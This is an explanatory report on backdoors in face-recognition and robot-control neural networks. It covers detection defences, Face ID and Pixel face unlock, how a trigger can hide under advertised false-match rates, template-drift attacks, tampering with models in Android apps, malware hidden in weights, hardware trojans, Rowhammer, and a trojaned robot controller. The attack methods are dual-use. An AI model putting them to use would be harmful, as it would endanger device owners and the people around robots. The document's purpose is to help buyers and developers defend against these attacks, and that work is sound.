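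A buyer can still screen each photo as it arrives. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) use five AI models that process both pictures and text to check whether a face image contains a trigger, and take the majority's answer. If each model missed 10% of triggers independently, the majority would miss only 0.9%, but in practice the models may well make the same mistakes, for example about ordinary sunglasses. The system then adds calculated noise to suspicious images to cancel the trigger, so a genuine user whom it flags by mistake can still get in. Wahida and colleagues report 100% accuracy on three datasets. However, if the trigger is somebody's own face, the photo contains nothing suspicious for the models to detect.

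Unnervik and colleagues' defence compares the results of two extractors from different sources, so it doesn't have to recognise a trigger. It runs every photo through both extractors and converts one's embedding into the other's format, using a simple formula learned from unlabelled photos. If the results don't match, the system rejects the photo. In the Bruce Lee example, the backdoored extractor would place him near Atkinson and the second one would not. Both extractors can have backdoors, as long as they don't have the same one.

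This approach could in principle also expose a hidden or merged person, since a second extractor would still recognise their face normally. It would not help against a backdoored detector if both extractors received the same distorted face. The wave pattern would also be a problem, because it can cause errors in extractors without a backdoor, and two of them might give the same wrong answer.

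## Judging a phone or other device from outside

A phone may use one face-recognition model to unlock and a different one in a banking app. The phone maker supplies the first, and the app's developer may supply the second. Different parties can alter the two models, and an outsider can inspect more of one than the other.

### Face unlock and face checks in apps

An app can use the phone's own face unlock to confirm the owner's identity. The phone runs its usual check and gives the app only the result. According to Android's *Biometrics*, this works only if the face unlock belongs to Class 2 or Class 3, the upper two of Android's three security classes. A Class 3 face unlock can also release secret keys that the phone stores for the app.

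Other apps come with their own face model or send pictures to a company's server. Identity checks that ask a new customer to turn their head usually work in one of these ways. The camera permission can help show whether an app does its own check or uses the phone's face unlock. An app with its own check has to ask for camera access. One that uses face unlock doesn't need access to check a face, because it never receives the picture.

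### Where the phone maker's model runs

Apple's *Biometric security* describes how Face ID, the iPhone's face unlock, works:

1. The camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face. It records infrared pictures and depth maps, which give the distance to each part of the face.
2. The phone signs these images and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own operating system and protected memory.
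3. Neural networks turn the face into an embedding and check for photos and masks.
4. The Secure Enclave compares the embedding with the stored template, the embeddings it kept when the owner enrolled.

The camera also varies the order of the images and uses a dot pattern specific to that phone, which makes it harder to feed in a recording.

Several safeguards protect this process. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that unchangeable code in the chip checks the signature on the Secure Enclave's operating system whenever the phone starts. If the check fails, the Secure Enclave won't run. Since the A14 chip, the face networks have shared hardware with other AI tasks, and a controller clears that hardware's state whenever it switches between tasks.

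Google's Pixel phones use the ordinary selfie camera for face unlock. Biometric Update's *Pixel 8 boasts improved biometrics with Face Unlock* reports that the Pixel 8's face unlock reached Class 3, while the Pixel 7's was only Class 1. Android's compatibility rules require Class 2 and 3 systems to compare faces in an isolated environment outside the main operating system, and to prevent malware that has taken over the operating system from inserting a false picture. The rules don't require this of Class 1 systems.

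| | iPhone with Face ID | Pixel 8 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Infrared and depth | Selfie camera |
| Where the comparison runs | Secure Enclave | An isolated environment, under Android's rules |
| Chance that a random person matches | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Under 1 in 50,000, the limit for every Android phone |
| Failed tries before the phone demands a passcode | 5 | At most 20, under Android's rules |

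These protections help protect the owner against a thief or a malicious app, but not against the phone maker or an insider who can get a file signed, because the phone will load a signed model whether or not it has a backdoor.

An outside data contributor would find it harder to plant a backdoor. Apple's *Facial matching security* puts the training set at over a billion images, including infrared and depth images from studies with consenting participants. An attacker can't plant images like these by posting photos on the web. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, a patch backdoor worked with 0.05% of the images poisoned, which would be 500,000 images out of a billion. Fewer might be enough if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, as it did in the language model studies.

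Updates can change the model after somebody has tested it, so a test of face unlock covers only the version that was on the phone that day. Google promises seven years of system and security updates in *The Pixel 11 series*. Apple requires the passcode for a software update, so a thief can't just install one on a locked phone. But Apple doesn't explain how it updates the face networks in its pages on facial matching and the Secure Enclave.

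### What the false-match rate leaves out

Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's iPhone at less than 1 in 1 million. The chance rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances, and is also higher for lookalike siblings and for children under 13.

A phone with a backdoor could meet this standard. The overall false-match rate is

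(share of attempts without the trigger) × (ordinary rate) + (share with the trigger) × (trigger's success rate).

Suppose ordinary strangers match 0.5 times per million attempts, one attempt in 10 million happens to include the trigger, and the trigger always works. The overall rate is then about 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 per million, still well under Apple's limit, even though an attacker who has the trigger gets in on the first try.

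Merging two people's identities would be even harder to notice. A test with 10,000 volunteers can compare 49,995,000 pairs. At a false match rate of 0.5 per million, it should produce about 25 false matches. A single merged pair would add one more, and only if both people had volunteered.

The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that false-acceptance and false-rejection rates do not account for an active attacker, so Android added tests with deliberate fakes. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* tells testers to enrol at least ten people and attack each person's enrolment at least ten times with printed photos, screens, videos or 3D-printed masks. A Class 3 phone may accept no more than 7% of these fakes overall. Google recommends enough attempts for a margin of error of five percentage points, so if the measured rate is 7%, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Biometric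 Update reports that an independent laboratory has to carry out the fake-face tests and verify the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates.

These tests are useful against thieves with a photo of the owner, but all the fakes imitate the owner's face, so the tests could miss a backdoor that responds to a stranger wearing a certain pair of glasses. Google says its face tests don't cover LED lights or patterns that act as master keys. It adds that nobody had yet shown these to work against systems that measure depth, but that they are possible in principle.

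The limit on failed tries also protects much better against random strangers than against triggers. Even a trigger that works 20% of the time, like Le Roux and colleagues' sticky note on different days, would have a 67% chance of succeeding within five independent tries and a 99% chance within twenty.

### What an outsider can inspect

Someone testing a finished phone can show it a face and see whether it unlocks, but they get no similarity score. They can't tell whether a slightly different face or pattern came closer to matching. Trigger inversion depends on that information, and a weight scan needs the model file.

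Even confirming the advertised false-match rate would take nearly three years on one phone. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1 million, a tester would need about 3 million attempts without a single match, at 30 seconds per attempt, the figure Google uses in planning its tests.

A small test for merged identities is more practical. Ten executives could enrol in turn, with the other nine trying to unlock the phone each time. This would take 90 attempts, or about 45 minutes plus the time for enrolment. It could reveal that the phone treats two of the executives as the same person, but not that it treats an executive and an outsider as the same person.

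A security researcher has got further into an older iPhone, the XR, whose Secure Enclave software had become readable after a decryption key leaked. In *Apple Neural Engine Internal*, a 2021 Black Hat Asia presentation, Wish Wu of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group reported finding the program that compares faces and the key for decrypting the face network's weights. However, Wu also needed the network's structure to reconstruct the model, and undocumented hardware instructions concealed it. An outsider without a leaked key would have had much less to analyze.

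Access to the weights would allow more tests, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide some backdoors even from an inspector who has the weights.

### Which attacks would unlock a phone

The insider attack that Le Roux and colleagues tested requires someone to enrol with the trigger, so it is of little use against a phone on which only the owner enrols. An attacker could try to enrol a face with the trigger later, but Android requires the phone's PIN, pattern or password to add a new face, and anyone who knows the PIN, pattern or password can already unlock the phone.

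An attacker might also get a trigger into the enrolment without the owner's knowledge. *Light Can Hack Your Face!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack using LED bulbs that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many phone cameras record a picture line by line, so the flicker leaves coloured stripes on the face. If a victim enrols under these lights, the stripes become part of the template, and an attacker under similar lights may match it. The attack succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% in physical tests with two phones, allowing three tries. The attacker doesn't have to alter the model but must control the lighting where the victim enrols. Face ID would probably resist this version because it uses infrared images. An owner can avoid the attack by enrolling at home.

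Merging two identities, as Zehavi and colleagues did, would let one chosen person unlock another chosen person's phone. The attacker must know both people in advance, have photos of them, and get an altered model onto the phone, either by controlling the maker's model or by getting around its signature check. A liveness check would not help, since the attacker is a real person using their own face. The stated false-match rate offers some protection. A phone that wrongly accepts fewer than one person in a million must have a far stricter threshold than Zehavi and colleagues used for most of their tests, and their merges worked less often when they set a stricter one.

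A master key would be the most serious attack because it could unlock any owner's phone, including phones set up years later. Guo and colleagues' master key worked in 2021, but Le Roux and colleagues' attempts on current extractors mostly failed. Both groups, however, planted their backdoors through training. A phone maker, or an insider who controls the finished software, could instead add a separate rule that accepts the face whenever a trigger is present. Either could also leave the face model unchanged and alter the program that acts on its output, which would be simpler and more reliable. A clean result on the face model alone therefore gives little assurance to a buyer who distrusts the maker.

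The researchers demonstrated the insider, merging and master-key attacks on research models, not on the face unlock of phones already on sale. Reese and colleagues' report that hidden triggers were not turning up in the wild is weak reassurance about face unlock, because the public repositories they scanned don't include Apple's or Google's models for it.

### Templates that update themselves

Faces change as people age, grow beards or start wearing glasses, so phones adjust the stored template over time. In a badly designed system, an attacker could use these adjustments to move the template towards their own face.

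Suppose a phone accepts a similarity of at least 0.6 and, after each match, moves the template halfway towards the new picture. The owner's embedding points at 0° and the attacker's at 60°. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, 0.5, so the phone rejects the attacker. With make-up and glasses, the attacker produces an embedding at 40°. The similarity is now 0.77, so the phone accepts the face and moves the template to 20°. The attacker's undisguised face is then 40° from the template, so it matches too. The owner is 20° away and still gets in, so nothing seems wrong to them.

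Apple's rules make this much harder. After a successful match, Face ID may use the new embedding for a limited number of further matches and then discards it. After a near miss, it adds a new embedding only if someone enters the passcode immediately, so a thief without the passcode can't use near misses to shift the template.

A relative who knows the passcode could do so, even by accident. If a lookalike brother often narrowly fails the face check and then types the passcode, Face ID may learn to recognise him. Changing the passcode might not undo this straight away. Apple says that resetting Face ID discards the added data, so an owner who has shared a passcode with a lookalike should reset Face ID as well as change the passcode.

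Google's *Unlock your Pixel device with your face* says that a Pixel phone updates the template with new face images and never sends the template off the device. (Google calls the template a "face model", but it isn't the neural network.) Google doesn't explain on that page which images qualify or how long they count, so a Pixel owner can't judge this risk in the same way. The owner can start afresh by deleting the template and enrolling again.

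Template updates could in theory also make the insider attack work without an insider. If the phone's model had a backdoor triggered by a certain pair of glasses, and the owner received those glasses as a gift, the phone might add an embedding of the owner wearing them to the template. Anyone else wearing the same glasses might then match.

Updates can also distort a tester's results. Entering the passcode after each failed attempt may gradually train the phone to recognize the test subjects' faces. Testers should therefore reset face unlock between subjects.

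### Models inside Android apps

Many Android apps store an AI model as an ordinary file in the app's package, which anyone can download and unpack. Researchers have repeatedly shown that they can alter such a model and put it back.

In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a backdoor to finished models without retraining them. They attached a small network that looks for a trigger object in the picture and outputs m, which is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. The altered model then calculates

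answer = m × (attacker's answer) + (1 − m) × (original answer).

When the backdoor does not detect its trigger, the user gets the model's original answer. The backdoor responded to real objects in front of a camera 93.5% of the time, took less than two milliseconds, and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by at most 1.4%. Of 116 Google Play apps that used AI models, 54 (47%) had a model that the researchers could easily replace, including some apps that used their models to verify faces.

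Anyone who compares the model's structure with the original can easily find the extra network. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that leaves the structure unchanged. It rebuilds a trainable version of the model from the app's file, retrains it on poisoned images and converts it back. The researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps. On the models they understood well enough to attack, their method's average success rate was 12.5% higher than DeepPayload's.

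The researchers looked only for models in two related formats, so the figure of 89 is not an estimate of how many apps are vulnerable. Their trigger consists of invisible changes that a program calculates separately for each image, so the attacker would normally have to alter the picture after the camera takes it. This makes it less practical against a camera than DeepPayload's trigger, which can be an object that somebody holds up.

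*MalModel* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that hides ordinary malware in the least significant digits of an AI model's weights and adds a trigger that controls when it runs. In one test, 2.09 MB of malware fit into a 4.73 MB model and lowered its accuracy by only 0.4%. VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs, flagged none of the altered apps. The attack worked on 24 of 58 apps with their own models (41%). But it needs extra code in the app to extract and start the malware, so comparing the app's code with the original would reveal it.

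| Study | Apps | Result | How an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 116 with AI models | 54 had easily replaceable models | Extra branch in the model |
| Hua and colleagues | 58 with AI models | Attack worked on 24 | Extra code in the app, extra branch in the model |
| Wei and colleagues | 38,387 of all kinds | 89 models extracted | Weights differ from the original |

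In all three studies, it was the researchers who altered the models. The results show that many apps were easy to tamper with, but they are not evidence that users had received a backdoor. To reach a user, an attacker would have to distribute an altered copy of the app, break into the developer's systems, or gain enough control over the phone to replace the file.

### What signing and encrypting a model would prevent

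Android requires every app to carry its developer's signature and rejects an update signed with a different key. An attacker therefore can't install an altered copy over the real app, but can persuade people to download the copy from another website and install it as a new app. Developers can also encrypt an app's AI model and have the app check a separate signature on the model before loading it.

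| What the attacker does | Encrypting the model | Checking the model's signature in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the model to study or retrain it | Makes this harder | Doesn't help |
| Replaces a model that the app downloads after installation | May help | Prevents it, if the signing key is safe |
| Distributes an altered copy of the whole app | Makes this harder | Doesn't help, because the attacker can remove the check |
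| Plants a backdoor in a public model before the developer downloads it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

An app has to decrypt its model to use it, so the key or the decrypted weights must be on the phone at some point. Encryption therefore only slows an attacker down. Even Apple stored the key for its face network inside the Secure Enclave's software, where Wu found it. The last row of the table matters because, as Wei and colleagues point out, many developers start from a public model instead of training their own.

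A bank may need to guard against its own customers, since a fraudster can run an altered app on their own phone and replace its face model with one that always reports a match. The bank can avoid trusting that result by comparing the faces on its own server. For an existing customer, it can instead rely on a Class 3 face unlock that releases a key stored in the phone's hardware. The altered app can't produce the key's signature unless the phone's own face check succeeds.

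### Chips and memory

A device can also misbehave even when its model file is clean. A hardware trojan is an extra circuit that changes a chip's calculations when certain numbers pass through it. To plant one, an attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture. An inspector who copies the model to another computer and tests it there will miss the trojan, because it is in the original chip. Android advises manufacturers to test face unlock on the actual device because results from other hardware can be inaccurate. Inspectors looking for a trojan also need to test the actual device, but they will find it only if their tests include the numbers that trigger it.

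An attacker can also change the weights while they are in memory. Computers often store a weight as 32 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the size and 23 for the digits. Flipping a single bit, the first of the eight size bits, from 0 to 1 changes the number 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A change this large would probably disrupt the model's ordinary answers too, so an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor would have to choose the bits carefully.

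Researchers showed in 2014 that a program can flip bits in some memory chips by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly, a technique called Rowhammer. The attacker has to run a program on the same device and flip the right bits. The model file in storage stays the same, so checking its fingerprint won't reveal the change, but restarting the device usually reloads the correct weights.

The iPhone's Secure Enclave defends against this by storing an authentication tag with each block of its memory and checking the tag whenever it reads the block. According to Apple, if a tag doesn't match, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts. A flipped bit would therefore be more likely to disable face unlock than to let a stranger in. Buyers of smart cameras and other cheaper devices should ask whether the device's memory has similar protection.

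### A backdoor in a robot

A backdoor in a robot can cause physical harm. In *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026) simulated a two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and returns to a charger. A neural network receives the robot's position, direction and destination, and sets the speed of each wheel.

The researchers added a second network that receives the same information and outputs one number. The system multiplies both wheel speeds by this number, which is normally 1, so the robot moves as usual. When the robot is in a 20 by 20 centimetre square near the charger, the number changes. In one version the robot stops before it can recharge, and in the other it speeds up dangerously. The published layer sizes imply that the second network has about 4,600 weights, compared with 100,000 in the main one.

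The attacker needs to get into the robot's supply chain or update system but does not need to touch the robot or see the training data. The main network stays the same, so scanning its weights would reveal nothing. An inspector would have to compare the whole control program with its design. Trigger searches such as Neural Cleanse don't fit because they expect a fixed set of labels, while the robot's network outputs continuous speeds.

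Younesi and colleagues describe the trigger as rare, but a robot that recharges regularly will keep entering that square. An acceptance test that included a trip to the charger would probably set off the backdoor, although the testers might blame a faulty sensor. An attacker could make the trigger rarer by also requiring a certain direction or destination. The attack worked in a simulation that lacked the sensor errors, wheel slip and safety systems of a real robot. A separate speed limiter and an emergency stop that the neural network can't override would reduce the danger from sudden acceleration, whatever the trigger was.

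### Who can check what

| Who | What they can check or do | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Phone user | Enrol alone, in ordinary lighting. Reset face unlock after sharing a passcode with a lookalike. Install apps from the official store, and keep the phone updated. Turn face unlock off if the risk is too high. | The maker's face model, the chip and every update |
| App developer | Compare the model's weights and structure with a trusted original. Sign the model, and check the signature before loading it. Test the converted version. Use Class 3 face unlock with a hardware key, or compare faces on a server. | The phone's own face unlock and the source of any public model |
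| Institutional buyer | Ask for the phone's biometric class and independent test report. Test important staff against one another. Turn off face unlock on managed Android phones if necessary. For cameras and robots, ask for the model files and training records, and test the actual device. | Merges with outsiders, rare triggers and anything the supplier leaves out |
| Phone maker | Inspect the training data, weights and chip design. Repeat parts of the training. Run trigger searches with full access. Require several people to approve each signed update. | Its own insiders and suppliers, and the limits of current detectors |
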